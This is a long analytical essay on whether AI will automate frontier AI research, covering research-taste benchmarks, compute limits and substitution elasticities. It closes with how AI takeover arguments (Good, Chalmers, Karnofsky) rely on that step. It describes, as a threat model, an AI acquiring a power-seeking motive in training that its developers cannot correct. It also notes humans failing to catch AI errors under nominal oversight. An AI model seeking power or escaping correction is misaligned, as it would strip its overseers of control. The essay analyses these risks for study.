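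Randomised trials would measure ability better. A company could randomly assign comparable projects to researchers working alone, researchers with agents, and agents working alone, then have people judge the results without knowing which group produced them. This would separate the effect of the agents from that of better researchers or easier projects, which usage data cannot do. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that trials take much more effort than ordinary tests or staff surveys. A trial of short projects would also miss ideas whose value becomes clear only after months.

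Whether people still make the decisions matters most for arguments about losing control of AI. Chan and colleagues propose recording how AI is used in high-stakes decisions and what agents have permission to do. They also suggest checking afterwards how well human oversight worked, which could reveal how many of AI's errors people missed. A company might report that people must approve every result, but if they approve almost everything and miss most of the errors, they contribute much less than this requirement suggests.

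Some of these figures are commercially sensitive, as Anthropic's redactions show. Toner and colleagues observe that the public learns about research automation almost entirely from patchy, voluntary releases by the companies. Chan and colleagues suggest that companies could report confidentially to governments, which might publish industry totals. Rivals would then not learn how a particular company had sped up its research, but the public could see whether the industry as a whole still relied on its researchers.

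These measurements would show whether AI research is more automated than other work only if researchers measured other jobs in the same way. They could build on a small experiment at Epoch AI. A staff member picked three tasks from real work at the organisation because they required long planning, creativity and taste, and spent 30 to 60 minutes on each trying to get AI agents to do it without help. Three tasks cannot represent an occupation, and he knew better than most people how to instruct an agent. But researchers could run a larger version with accountants, lawyers and AI researchers, giving every agent the same time and having experienced members of each profession decide whether they would accept the work.

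## Whether research judgment lags behind other skills

AI agents now write most of the code at frontier companies, but people still choose most of the experiments. How soon AI could do all of the research therefore depends heavily on research taste, the ability to judge which experiments are worth running. If taste is much harder for AI than the skills most jobs require, AI could do most paid work and still need people to direct AI development.

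*TastyBench*, a LessWrong post of December 2025, divides research taste into strategic taste, which is choosing what problem to work on, and tactical taste, which is choosing how to approach it. Suppose a company's model makes mistakes when it reads long documents. Researchers use strategic taste to decide that this problem deserves the next three months. They then use tactical taste to decide whether to try new training data or a new design first, and whether an improvement of half a per cent is real or noise. Tactical taste is roughly what other writers call experimental taste, and it is much easier to test than strategic taste.

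### Why taste might be slow to automate

Many AI researchers expect AI to find coming up with ideas harder than executing them. Field and colleagues interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025, and 15 of them, including both optimists and sceptics about automated research, distinguished between the two. Many of the 15 thought AI lacked creativity, while two thought the difficulty was telling good ideas from bad ones. A model can produce a thousand ideas overnight, but if it can't rank them, a person still has to choose which ones to test, or the company has to test them all.

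A PhD student among the interviewees argued that most research ideas are mediocre and a few matter enormously. The student said that models tend to learn what is typical in their data, and that even experts with decades of experience struggle to recognise the exceptional ideas. A more hopeful scientist at a frontier company called a model's ability to rank its own answers a threshold for self-improvement, and said that models had been unable to do this until fairly recently. Only 25 of the 182 people invited took part and the sample was not random, so the interviews are better evidence of how researchers reason than of how many hold each view.

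There is good reason to expect research taste to lag, because it has fewer examples to learn from. A model can practise fixing bugs on millions of examples, but a researcher may commit to only a few directions in several years, and ideas that nobody tries leave no results. Each example also takes a lot of work to produce. *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (Wen, Si and colleagues, 2025) used 35 ideas that researchers had carried out for an earlier study, spending an average of 103 hours on each. These were ideas for prompting existing models, and such ideas are among the easiest to test.

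Experts also disagree about which ideas are good. Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) recruited ten AI safety researchers to score 135 research proposals, all written by Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6, for a benchmark called *TASTE*. At first, when one researcher preferred one proposal to another, other researchers agreed only 53% of the time, little better than chance. Sometimes a researcher had misread a proposal, but more often they disagreed about how well a technique would work or how much weight to give importance, novelty and likelihood of success. Training a model on such scores would mostly teach it the opinions of particular raters.

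Even a clear expert preference can be misleading. *rTaste* (Kanke, 2026) describes two studies by Chenglei Si and colleagues. In the first, expert researchers rated ideas from language models as more novel than ideas from people. In the second, researchers carried out the ideas, and the models' advantage disappeared.

### Why machines might learn it anyway

People who expect AI to develop research judgment quickly can point out that human researchers learn it by running experiments, seeing what happens and gradually getting better at predicting results. A machine could learn the same way from far more experiments than any one person will see.

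Wen and colleagues tested whether language models could predict which of two ideas from published papers had done better on a set of benchmarks. The ideas in each pair had a common goal, such as getting a chatbot to break its safety rules. The researchers trained GPT-4.1 on 6,000 pairs and gave it a tool for looking up earlier papers. It chose correctly in 77% of 1,585 new pairs, each of which included at least one idea published after the model's training data ended. Models without this training did no better than guessing, even with the same tool.

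The comparison with people is less decisive than it looks. Twenty-five experts in language processing judged 45 of the pairs, with five experts on each topic. Their majority vote was right on 48.9% of the pairs and the trained system on 64.4%, a difference of seven pairs. When Wen and colleagues counted only the best expert on each topic, the human score rose to 60%, two pairs behind the system. The experts spent only about nine minutes on each judgment. On the unpublished ideas from the earlier study, the system was right in 21 of 33 cases, a result that coin tosses would match or beat about one time in twelve.

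Later work also suggests that models can learn from results. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) reports that small models trained on past outcomes matched or beat frontier models at a similar task. Researchers at Amazon and several universities collected over 2,600 records of AI experiments for *Language Models as AI Research World Models* (2026). The experiments had used more than 171,000 hours on high-end graphics processors. The researchers gave models knowledge drawn from these records and had them choose which experiments to run. The best improvement the models found was 15.8% larger when the knowledge came from the same kind of experiment, and 11.6% larger when it came from other kinds. This knowledge could help more than switching models or letting them think longer.

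Frontier companies have many more such records than outsiders, so they are well placed to train models in research taste. But the models in these studies became better judges of AI research by learning from AI research, so their improvement gives little support to the claim that automating most paid work includes automating frontier AI research. The models that Wen and colleagues tested without this training could already do a wide range of other tasks, but they couldn't predict which idea would work.

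When Wen and colleagues gave the older, weaker GPT-3.5 the same training, its accuracy rose only from 45% to 54%. Experience in the field seems to have helped mainly a model that already had enough general ability to use it.

### Measuring taste in hours of computing

*TasteVal* (2026) provides the most direct comparison between AI and human experimental taste. Jaffe and Sherburn wrote eight tasks for it that resemble frontier research, including choosing training data, training language models from scratch and making models resist hostile prompts. They keep these tasks secret so that no model can train on them, but they published a similar task that they didn't use. The published task is to choose the best 500 million tokens of training text from a pool of about 5 billion, in nine languages, for a small model with a fixed design.

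Jaffe and Sherburn divided the work between two agents to separate research taste from programming skill. The model under test acts as the researcher and describes an experiment in words. A coding agent, always Claude Opus 4.8, then writes the code, runs it on a single high-end graphics processor and reports the results, and the researcher decides what to try next. The researcher has up to 120 hours in total and can use the processor for up to 40 of them. Its final result is scored on test data it has never seen.

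They also recruited 24 human experts who had recently worked at organisations such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. At least two experts attempted each task, with the same coding agent and limits, and the best human attempt became the baseline for that task. The experts first spent 4 to 16 paid hours reading about the field, and they could not use AI to design experiments or interpret results.

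Taste is measured as a saving in computing time. In the simplest case,

compute multiplier = hours the expert needed to reach a score / hours the model needed to reach the same score.

Suppose the expert's best score comes at the end of the 40 hours and a model reaches it after 20. The multiplier is 40 / 20 = 2, so each hour of the model's experiments achieved as much as two of the expert's. If the model ends with a lower score, Jaffe and Sherburn look up when the expert first reached that score. If that was after 10 hours and the model needed its full 40, the multiplier is 10 / 40 = 0.25. They took the geometric mean over six runs on each task and then over the tasks, so that a 4 and a 0.25 average out to 1.

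Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest multiplier of the 20 models tested, which were released between 2023 and 2026. It scored 2.3 (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37), compared with 0.03 for GPT-4. The multiplier of the best available models doubled every 14 months until December 2025 and every 3.0 months after that (95% interval 1.7 to 5.0). The interviews with Field and colleagues took place just before this acceleration.

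The intervals for individual models are wide because there are only eight tasks and the results differ between them, sometimes by a factor of ten or more. Jaffe and Sherburn are more confident in the trend than in any one model's number. The 2.3 figure is also partly indirect, because they compared the newest models with Claude Opus 5.0 and converted the result into human terms. They did this because a direct comparison gives a model no credit for going beyond the expert's best score.

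A second measure, which ignores computing time, shows no acceleration. It places the model's final score on a scale where a deliberately weak solution is 0 and the expert's final score is 1. On this scale, the best models' results have doubled about every 14.6 months over the whole period.

Both trends can be right because gains usually become harder to find as a run goes on, so a slightly better researcher can reach a given score much sooner. In an invented example, one model matches the expert's final score after 20 hours and finishes at 1.05, and a later model matches it after 10 hours and finishes at 1.10. The compute multiplier has doubled from 2 to 4, while the final score has risen by less than 5%. A 3-month doubling time therefore does not mean that models' discoveries become twice as good every three months.

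Two further results suggest that the acceleration does not extend to every part of taste. Jaffe and Sherburn asked models to predict the scores of 1,173 experiments from the main runs. A crude guess is that the score will not change, and models have closed only about half the gap between that guess and the best prediction that random variation allows. If the slow trend continues, they will have closed 90% of it by October 2030. In the transcripts, the best human experts first measured how much results varied by chance and then ignored improvements smaller than that. Claude Fable 5.1, one of the strongest models, rarely repeated an experiment to check whether a result was due to chance.

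### What the eight tasks leave out

Every task in TasteVal comes with the problem already chosen, so a model can do very well on the benchmark without being able to decide what is worth working on. Jaffe and Sherburn acknowledge this and warn that a forecast for taste as a whole would be too fast if problem choice improves more slowly.

The tasks also have clear scores, usually available in under ten minutes. Frontier researchers often have to invent their own measure of progress, which may turn out to be a poor one. To test how much this matters, Jaffe and Sherburn rewrote four of the tasks so that the instructions mentioned a hidden score but didn't explain how it was calculated. Claude Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and the older Claude Opus 4.5's fell from 0.14 to 0.06.

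With only four tasks, neither drop was statistically significant. The human experts could see their scores as they worked, so the lower numbers may also understate how well models would do against people who couldn't. Still, a drop of half is enough to move the better of the two models from slightly above the experts to below them.

The models' solutions were not very original either. Jaffe and Sherburn had another model, with web access, compare 540 final submissions with the existing literature and sort them into four classes. "Tuned" submissions adjusted a known recipe, "composed" ones combined known parts in a new way, "modified" ones changed a part substantially, and "invented" ones contained a new part. None of the 540 submissions counted as invented, nor did any of about 1,600 experiments from the most successful runs.

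But 20% of the human submissions were tuned, 72% composed and 8% modified, so none counted as invented either. The result therefore does not show that people are more inventive than models. Forty hours on one processor may leave little time for invention, or these tasks may not need it. The lack of inventions matters little if most progress at the frontier also comes from combining and adjusting known parts, but if that progress depends on a few new ideas, the benchmark has not tested the most important skill.

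The study may understate the models' abilities. A run with Claude Opus 5.5 cost $282 on average, against $9,123 for a human expert, and a company could spend some of the difference on more thinking. When Jaffe and Sherburn made Claude Opus 5.0 keep thinking between experiments, its multiplier rose by 38%, although the interval includes no change. The companies also may not have trained their models for experimental taste yet, and doing so might speed up the trend. Splitting the work between two agents doesn't seem to have hurt performance, since Claude Opus 4.8 did about as well when it wrote its own code.

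### When the model has to choose

Kanke tested a freer kind of choice by giving six recent models seven new papers on language processing, with no suggestion of what to investigate. Working alone or as a team of copies, each model proposed five small experiments per paper, predicted their results and ranked the experiments. Separate AI agents then tried to run every experiment, and AI auditors judged the results.

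Of the 415 experiments, the auditors and other AI judges rated 194 as sound, valuable and new. Only 73 of these also went beyond the paper in a way most researchers would not have thought of, and 5% of the experiments that ran opened a new direction. The models were also poor at picking the best of their own proposals. Their top choice matched the auditors' in 38% of cases, compared with 20% for a random pick, but choosing whichever experiment they had written down first worked about as well. Kanke had no human comparison group, and people may also find it hard to pick the best of their own ideas.

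*IdeaTaste* (2026) compares the proposals of AI agents with the research that people later published. The agents often chose the same directions as the researchers but seldom the same concrete approaches. Where their ideas differed from the published work, they tended to be weaker, rather than good ideas the researchers had overlooked. This seems to conflict with the results of Jaffe and Sherburn, whose models were good at finding an approach to a given problem. Feedback may explain the difference, because a model in their study saw the result of each experiment before choosing the next, while a model that writes a proposal has to get the approach right in advance.

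Models also do poorly at predicting which proposals researchers will prefer. For the final version of their benchmark, Baig, Joren and Benton kept 92 pairs of proposals on which one researcher had a strong and confident preference after discussion with a colleague. Other researchers' scores agreed with these preferences 77% of the time. The best model, Claude Fable 5, matched them 60% of the time, and the rest were close to chance. Despite instructions not to, the models gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question that had prompted it, which explains part of the gap and looks fixable. When Baig and colleagues removed the question, accuracy on 18 of the pairs rose by 17 percentage points.

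Nobody carried out the proposals, so a model that disagrees with these researchers is not necessarily wrong. *Eliciting Research Taste in LLMs through Future Research Direction Choice* (2026) has the same problem. The eight models it tested often and consistently preferred directions for further work that a paper's authors had not recommended. Those authors know their subject, but they may recommend what they plan to do next rather than what would be most valuable.

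Models can also overrate research proposals. *SoundnessBench* (Ho, Liu and colleagues, 2026) pairs 1,099 machine-learning proposals, drawn from papers submitted to a leading conference, with reviewers' ratings of how sound the work was. According to Kanke's summary, models that judged the proposals were strongly biased towards approval. An automated laboratory with this bias would waste much of its computing power on experiments that a careful reviewer would reject.

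The companies' own behaviour is consistent with a lag in research judgment. Kanke cites a METR risk assessment of four frontier companies, covering February and March 2026, that found no sign of agents choosing research directions or deciding how to spend money at any of them. Companies might keep these decisions from agents out of caution or habit, but they have strong incentives to delegate whatever agents do well.

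### Whether other jobs need the same judgment

Even if taste is hard for AI, other jobs may require it as much as research does. A manager chooses whom to hire, an investor which company to back, and a designer which of several sketches to develop. Like researchers, they choose between uncertain options, wait a long time for results, and then have trouble telling skill from luck. If AI could do these jobs as well as people, it would seem to have something like research taste already. Taste would then be no reason to expect AI research to be automated last, and the inclusion claim would be more plausible.

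However, AI could do most paid work without doing these jobs. Managers hold a small share of American jobs, and professional investors and designers hold even smaller shares. Supporters of the argument therefore have to show that ordinary jobs also require this kind of judgment.

Other jobs require some of the same judgment as research. Hasty code can pass the same tests as clean code, and the difference may appear only months later, when someone has to change the code. A nurse has to decide which of several vague complaints to follow up. Jobs like these would be hard to automate completely without some ability to foresee distant consequences. But if "most paid work" refers to tasks instead of whole jobs, AI could do the routine tasks and leave the few difficult decisions to people, both in nursing and in AI research.

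Some evidence suggests that research and other skilled work require similar judgment. In *The Tasteful Agent*, Pan, Liu and colleagues (2026) collected 502 decisions that AI agents had faced during long tasks, 390 in software engineering and 112 in machine-learning research. Each decision had two options, and the records showed which one worked out better. The researchers showed 14 models the record up to each decision and asked them to choose. An answer counted as correct only if the model picked the better option with the two presented in either order, so guessing would succeed 25% of the time. The best model, GPT-5.6 Sol, averaged 59.7% over the two fields.

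The difference in scores between engineering and research was fairly small. It was smaller than the difference between mistakes that an agent later noticed and corrected and mistakes that it never noticed. The corrected mistakes were harder for the models to foresee. Scores depended much more on whether the decisive fact was already visible in the record. The models averaged 62.3% when it was, but 21.0%, slightly below guessing, when it emerged only after substantial further work. Letting two of the models reason for longer made almost no difference, probably because the evidence they needed did not yet exist.

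If judgment is hard because feedback is slow, many ordinary decisions should be harder for AI than many research decisions. A manager may need a year to learn whether a new employee was a good choice, and an investor may need a decade, but a researcher can see the result of a small training experiment the same afternoon. However, Pan and colleagues compared only two kinds of computer work, and their research decisions came from short, well-defined tasks. They did not test managers' decisions or choices between whole research programmes.

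Judgment might also fail to carry over from one field to another. People who are good at predicting which restaurants will succeed usually can't predict which method for training a language model will work. Pan and colleagues showed that a model can learn judgment from recorded outcomes. After they trained a small model on one set of engineering tasks, its accuracy on decisions from other engineering tasks rose from 30.0% to 47.9%. This is transfer within one profession, and they did not report whether the model also became better at research decisions. The Amazon records show transfer between kinds of AI experiment, which is also a much smaller step than from management to research.

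A lag in research judgment matters less if a single AI system learns each job from experience, since that system could presumably learn AI research too once a company shared its records. But separate systems, each trained on one profession's past decisions, might have good judgment in many other fields and none in AI research.

Frontier research may also need better judgment than most jobs do. In many jobs it is enough to avoid bad choices, because the acceptable options are about equally good. The PhD student's long tail makes research different. Suppose 99 of 100 ideas are worth 1 unit each and the last is worth 1,000. Someone who can rule out 50 of the ordinary ideas has better than average judgment, but still has only a 1 in 50 chance of picking the valuable one. Investors in young companies face similar odds, so AI that reliably beat the best of them would be good evidence that research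 taste is not uniquely hard. But there are so few of these investors that AI could take over nearly all other work without matching them.

A company with enough computing power could partly make up for weak judgment by testing more ideas. This would be easiest with cheap, quick experiments, which are also the ones models learn from fastest. AI may therefore match good researchers at designing experiments before it matches good managers at running a department. Choosing which problems deserve years of work and a company's largest training runs is different, because the results take as long to arrive as they do in management and an adequate choice may be worth little. AI could become able to do most paid work without being able to make that choice well.

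## What limited computing power changes

Testing ideas takes computing power, or compute, and even the richest AI companies have less of it than their researchers want. People who doubt that AI will soon take over AI research often call compute the bottleneck, but this mixes up three questions: whether a machine can do a researcher's job, whether anyone gives it the hardware it needs, and how much its work then yields.

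Scarce compute limits how many experiments researchers can run and how much they discover, but it has little bearing on their ability to do research. An astronomer without telescope time can still do astronomy, though she won't discover much. A company with hardware for only 100 large experiments a year faces the same limit whether people or machines choose them. If machines chose and interpreted the experiments as well as people do, and more cheaply, the company could replace all its researchers and still make discoveries no faster than before.

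Compute affects whether automation is feasible in one way, through its cost. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes experimental compute, which is used to test ideas, from inference compute, which is used to run the AI that produces them. Human researchers need experimental compute too, so its price gives them no advantage over machines. Inference compute is more like a salary, and if it costs more than the salary it would replace, automation is not yet feasible.

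### What experiments cost

Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on compute for research and development in 2024, and that only about a tenth of this paid for the final training runs of the models it released. The rest paid for experiments, artificial training data and other research. Epoch AI said the total was on course to reach about $9 billion in 2025.

Salaries are small compared with the cost of compute. Inference Magazine's *How much economic growth from AI should we expect, how soon?* argues that a well-run AI company should always have more ideas than compute to test them, because a company with idle machines could cheaply hire more people to use them. It quotes a Google DeepMind researcher's guess that work on the company's Gemini models would go perhaps five times as fast with ten times the compute.

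Companies save compute by testing ideas on small models first. They can run a thousand tests at a thousandth of the full size with the compute that one full-size test would use, but this helps only if the small tests' results predict what happens in large models.

Results from small models sometimes don't hold for large ones. Suppose one training method saves 10% of the compute at every size, while another uses 5% more on small models but saves 40% on the largest. A company that tested only small models would choose the first method and miss the larger saving. Something like this has happened with the transformer, the design behind today's language models. Chan and colleagues note that its advantage is large with a lot of training compute and relatively small with little. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms have cut the compute needed for initial training by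 a factor of 1.5 a year at small scale and 2.5 a year at the frontier.

If small tests are reliable, thousands of automated researchers could each get useful results from a little hardware. If every promising idea needs a test near full size, most of those tests would have to wait for hardware. Good research taste would reduce wasted tests, but even the best researcher needs to run some experiments.

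Some research, such as making a trained model run faster, needs little compute. But Cunningham and colleagues point out that some improvements have low limits. If a program already uses half of a chip's capacity, better code can at most double its speed.

### How far labour can replace compute

Economists measure how easily one input can replace another by the elasticity of substitution. If wages rise by 10% relative to the price of compute, and companies respond by using about 7% more compute per worker, the elasticity is about 0.7. A standard formula connects it to output:

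Y = [aL^r + (1 − a)K^r]^(1/r), where r = (s − 1)/s.

Here Y is research output, L is research labour, K is compute, s is the elasticity and *a* is the weight of labour. For simplicity, Y, L and K all equal 1 today. If s is 1 or more, output can grow without limit as labour grows, even with fixed compute. (At exactly 1, the formula becomes Y = L^a × K^(1 − a).) If s is below 1, r is negative, so L^r shrinks towards zero as labour grows and the fixed supply of compute caps output.

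With s = 0.7 and *a* = 0.5, r is about −0.43. If labour becomes unlimited while compute stays at 1, the labour term disappears and

Y = 0.5^(1/r) = 0.5^(−2.33) ≈ 5.

Ten times as many researchers as today would produce 2.4 times as much, and a thousand times as many would produce 4.5 times as much. An infinite number would produce only about five times as much.

Chan and colleagues argue that a larger research workforce could matter a great deal, because progress would probably slow dramatically with ten times fewer human researchers. But adding researchers need not speed up progress as much as losing them slows it. In this example, a tenfold cut in researchers divides output by four, while a tenfold increase multiplies it by only 2.4.

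The ceiling also depends on the weight of labour, *a*. If a company minimises its costs, *a* equals labour's share of its research spending today. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that researchers' salaries made up about a third of the cost of training models. With *a* at one third, the ceiling falls from about 5 to 2.6. The DeepMind researcher's guess of a fivefold gain from ten times the compute would imply an even lower ceiling. With s at 0.7, that gain requires *a* to be about 0.2, and then even unlimited labour would not double output. But the guess was an offhand remark in an interview, so it is weak evidence.

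The figure of 0.7 comes from the Epoch AI essay in which Erdil and Barnett argue that AI will automate research late. They took it from a 2014 study by Oberfield and Raval, who estimated how easily labour and capital replace each other in American manufacturing. A factory that hires more workers without buying machines soon runs out of useful things for them to do, but it isn't obvious that AI research is similar. Extra researchers could think harder about which experiments to run, or learn more from each result.

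Erdil and Barnett say they know of no good estimate of the elasticity for AI research, and they accept that it could be 1 or more. They also point out that, among the software fields they compared, AI has had the fastest growth in experimental compute and the fastest gains in efficiency, each about three- to fourfold a year. This suggests that experiments are important, but they acknowledge that it does not show how far labour could replace experiments.

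### What AI companies' spending suggests

*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) gives the first estimate for AI companies of how easily labour can substitute for compute. It uses 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese company DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to staff, and the companies used far more of it per employee. Whitfill and Wu estimated an elasticity of 2.58 from how strongly the mix of compute and staff responded to prices. That would make labour a good substitute for compute.

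They then counted experiments instead of raw compute. If a company has ten times as much research compute, but its largest model also takes ten times as much compute to train, it can run no more experiments near full size than before. By this measure, experiments became more expensive relative to wages, yet the companies spent a growing share of their money on them. The estimated elasticity was −0.10. The model doesn't allow negative values, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers add nothing unless they get extra experiments.

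The table applies the formula to these values, with *a* set to 0.5 and compute held fixed, except in the first row, where the number of experiments is held fixed instead.

| Elasticity | Where it comes from | Output with 10 times the labour | With 1,000 times | With unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Whitfill and Wu, counting experiments near full size | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.7 | US manufacturing | 2.4 | 4.5 | 5 |
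| 0.89 | Whitfill and Wu, raw compute with prices calculated differently | 2.9 | 16 | About 300 |
| 2.58 | Whitfill and Wu, raw compute | 4.6 | 330 | No limit |

The elasticity of 0.89 comes from one of Whitfill and Wu's checks on their own result. Because it is below 1, labour and compute change from substitutes to complements, but the resulting ceiling of about 300 times today's output would have little effect for a long time. For the near future, how far the elasticity is below 1 therefore matters more than whether it is below 1.

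Whitfill and Wu had limited data. Their staff numbers include people who do no research, and they had to estimate many of the wages and guess which chips each company used. They had no record of how much compute went to research, so they assumed it was a third of training compute at every company in every year, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's experiments and other research that year cost about nine times as much as its final training runs, although the two sources may separate research from training differently.

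Using the wrong ratio would not change either elasticity if the true ratio was constant, but a ratio that changed over the years could distort both. Whitfill and Wu warn that it could badly distort the elasticity based on experiments, because their assumption holds the number of those experiments constant over the whole decade.

Better data would not settle which version is right. If small experiments that use little compute remain informative as frontier models grow, raw compute is the right measure, and labour may be able to replace much of it. If useful experiments have to grow in proportion to the frontier model, automated researchers would soon run short of compute for them. More efficient algorithms would not solve this by themselves, because they reduce the compute each experiment needs but also let the company train a more powerful frontier model on the same hardware.

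Whitfill and Wu both helped write *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, which describes their earlier findings as inconclusive. It suggests that companies randomly give research teams different amounts of labour and compute and compare their progress. This would be expensive, but varying the amount of AI labour instead of human labour would be cheaper. A still cheaper option is to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

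The managers' answers might not help much. With *a* at 0.5, doubling the researchers raises output by 38% if the elasticity is 0.7 and by 47% if it is 2.58, and few managers could tell these gains apart. The two elasticities give very different results only when labour grows by a large factor, and no company can observe that until it has the automated researchers.

### Who decides what runs

AI can do frontier research only if someone lets it use the necessary hardware. Epoch AI counts five developers at the frontier of AI compute at the end of 2025. Some of them rent hardware. OpenAI rents most of its capacity from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*, and SpaceX rents some of its own capacity to Anthropic and Google. Epoch AI also thinks most of the world's AI compute probably doesn't go to frontier AI. But a frontier experiment requires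 a large cluster as well as the developer's unreleased models, code and data, and only a few companies can bring these together.

Suppose AI does most of the work in accounting firms, hospitals and haulage companies. The accounting firm's AI might be able to design a good experiment in training language models, but the firm has no computing cluster to run it on and no reason to pay for one, so it uses the AI for accounts. AI could therefore do most paid work while people still did all the frontier research.

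This doesn't refute the inclusion claim, which is about what AI would be *able* to do. But it means we can't conclude that AI is doing frontier research just because it is doing most paid work. That conclusion also requires an assumption about what a handful of companies will decide.

One reply is that those companies also develop the AI, so they don't have to persuade anyone to lend them a cluster. They can move compute from customers to their own automated researchers whenever they think it worthwhile. The trade-off between serving customers and speeding up internal research came up in ten of the 25 interviews by Field and colleagues. One participant thought that $100,000 of compute might be worth $1 million in researchers' salaries. Half of the 20 participants who gave a clear answer expected companies to keep research-capable AI to themselves.

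Other participants pointed out that companies need the money that customers and investors bring in. Inference Magazine roughly guessed in early 2025 that about 60% of an AI company's compute serves customers and about 10% goes to experiments. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* describes a fictional leading company that devotes much more of its compute to automated research, with 35% going to experiments and 5–10% to running the AI systems that do it.

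### How many automated researchers could run

Chan and colleagues reached their estimate that a single developer could run millions of researchers by dividing the text its computers can generate by the text a day of research takes:

automated researchers = tokens generated per day / tokens per researcher per day.

Chan and colleagues estimate OpenAI's capacity at about 10 trillion tokens a day. On a benchmark of AI research tasks, models produced about 500,000 tokens per run, with runs lasting up to eight hours. Dividing the daily capacity by the tokens per run gives the equivalent of 20 million researchers. They allow for a tenfold error in either direction, so their range is 2 million to 200 million.

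They follow a method that Epoch AI used in October 2025 for digital workers in general. Epoch AI started from about 19 trillion tokens a day. If a day's work equals the 240,000 tokens a person would get through by thinking at normal speed for eight hours, OpenAI could run about 80 million digital workers. If a day's work instead takes as many tokens as GPT-5 used on software tasks of known length, the estimate is 2.4 to 24 million. Epoch AI settled on 7 million, with a 90% interval from 400,000 to about 300 million.

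Epoch AI counted workers only for tasks that AI could already do. Chan and colleagues assumed that expert AI would cost the same to run as today's AI, but expert research might take far more computing. OpenAI's median researcher uses $600 worth of AI a day. At $10 per million tokens, the price Epoch AI used for GPT-5, that would buy 60 million tokens, 120 times what Chan and colleagues allowed. If each automated researcher needed that much, OpenAI's 10 trillion tokens would support about 170,000 of them, which is still many times the number of people who do frontier research worldwide.

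Inference Magazine argues that a company might still run no automated researchers. Compute used to run them can't be used for experiments, so the company should run "zero copies" unless they have better ideas than the best people. This argument depends on automated researchers needing a lot of compute. On Chan and colleagues' central estimate, 10,000 of them would use only 0.05% of OpenAI's inference compute. Even if they needed 120 times as much, they would use 6%, and the company would save the salaries of the people they replaced.

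The output of 20 million researchers is much less certain. Suppose a company has 3,000 human researchers and $9 billion a year for research compute, or $3 million each. The same budget would give 20 million automated researchers $450 each. With *a* at 0.5, this increase in labour would raise output less than fivefold if the elasticity is 0.7, and about 2,200-fold if it is 2.58.

The larger figure also assumes that millions of researchers can work in parallel. Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* summarizes Phil Trammell's argument that progress may depend on how well they can divide the work, coordinate it and combine the results. Some discoveries depend on earlier ones, so they can't be made in parallel however many researchers are available.

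A company short of computing power for experiments would have little use for 20 million AI researchers. It might run a few thousand copies of its best system and use the rest of its hardware for their experiments. Research might then be fully automated but only slightly faster than it is now.

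## How arguments for AI takeover use the step

Anyone arguing that AI could take over has to explain how AI systems that people can switch off would give way to systems that could overpower people. Many writers suppose that AI systems will automate AI research and develop successors far more capable than people.

The argument also depends on AI systems having a motive to take over. Holden Karnofsky (2021), in *Forecasting Transformative AI, Part 1*, gives the example of a system rewarded in training whenever it gains control of more electric power, because this often accompanies new technology or higher profits. The system might come to seek electric power for its own sake, and its developers might not notice this until the system was very powerful. They could probably correct the motive in a weak system, but perhaps not in one more capable than they are.

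### Better at everything

Good (1966) gave the argument its best-known form. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass "all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines. Good thought an "intelligence explosion" would follow and people would never need to invent anything again, provided the machine was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

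Good's definition of ultraintelligence covers *all* intellectual activities, so the step to machine design is valid. But this makes the definition very demanding. AI that could replace every accountant and lawyer but could not design machines would not be ultraintelligent, so Good's argument would not apply to it.

Good had earlier put the events in a different order. In *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata* (1959), he imagined a machine that was simply good enough to design a better one. The explosion would follow, then machines would take over the problems of science and technology, and only after that would people no longer need to work. This is close to the view that AI will automate research first.

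The philosopher David Chalmers (2010) set out Good's reasoning more formally in *The Singularity*. He distinguishes three levels of machine intelligence. "AI" is at least as intelligent as an average human, "AI+" is more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and "AI++" is as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. He argues that AI will probably lead to AI+, and AI+ to AI++, unless something intervenes.

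AI at the lowest of these levels could probably do a lot of paid work, since people of average intelligence do a lot of it. But Chalmers does not need the inclusion claim, because this AI does not have to do AI research as long as people keep improving AI after it reaches the average human level. He argues for the step from AI to AI+ on the grounds that the method that produced the AI can probably be improved. If people created the AI with a learning algorithm, for example, they could improve the algorithm themselves. His argument requires machines to design their successors only from AI+ onwards.

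From AI+ onwards, Chalmers relies on his "proportionality thesis", which holds that increases in intelligence bring proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems. He accepts that it could be false, because "systems that are more intelligent need not be better designers". The inclusion claim has the same weakness, because it also depends on inferring an ability to improve AI from other abilities, and a system might have those without being able to improve AI.

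Chalmers also gives a version that does without the idea of general intelligence. It uses two capacities:

- *G* is a capacity that amplifies itself, meaning that systems with more of it are proportionately better at creating systems with more of it. Programming ability might be an example.
- *H* is a capacity that people care about, such as the capacity to do science or to take over the world.

If people can create systems with more of a capacity *G* than they have, and large enough increases in *G* always bring some increase in another capacity *H*, both will explode unless something intervenes. In a takeover argument, *G* would be skill at AI research and *H* would be the ability to overpower people. The ability to do most paid work is different from both, so a forecast about paid work supports a conclusion about *G* only with a further premise linking the two. Chalmers stresses that the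 question of which capacities rise together is substantive.

Chalmers makes the argument easier to defend in two ways. The capacities need to rise together only in some type of system that people can build, not in every possible machine. The process could also start with a system far below human level overall, provided it could design better systems. He thinks it isn't obvious that such systems are possible, but if they are, an intelligence explosion could begin long before AI could do most jobs.

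### Research inside the definition

Karnofsky avoids the step by defining the relevant AI by its research ability. He calls it PASTA, a "Process for Automating Scientific and Technological Advancement": AI that could automate essentially everything people do to speed up scientific and technological progress. He introduces the term partly to get away from debates about AGI, and thinks something narrower than AGI would be enough to make this the most important century in history.

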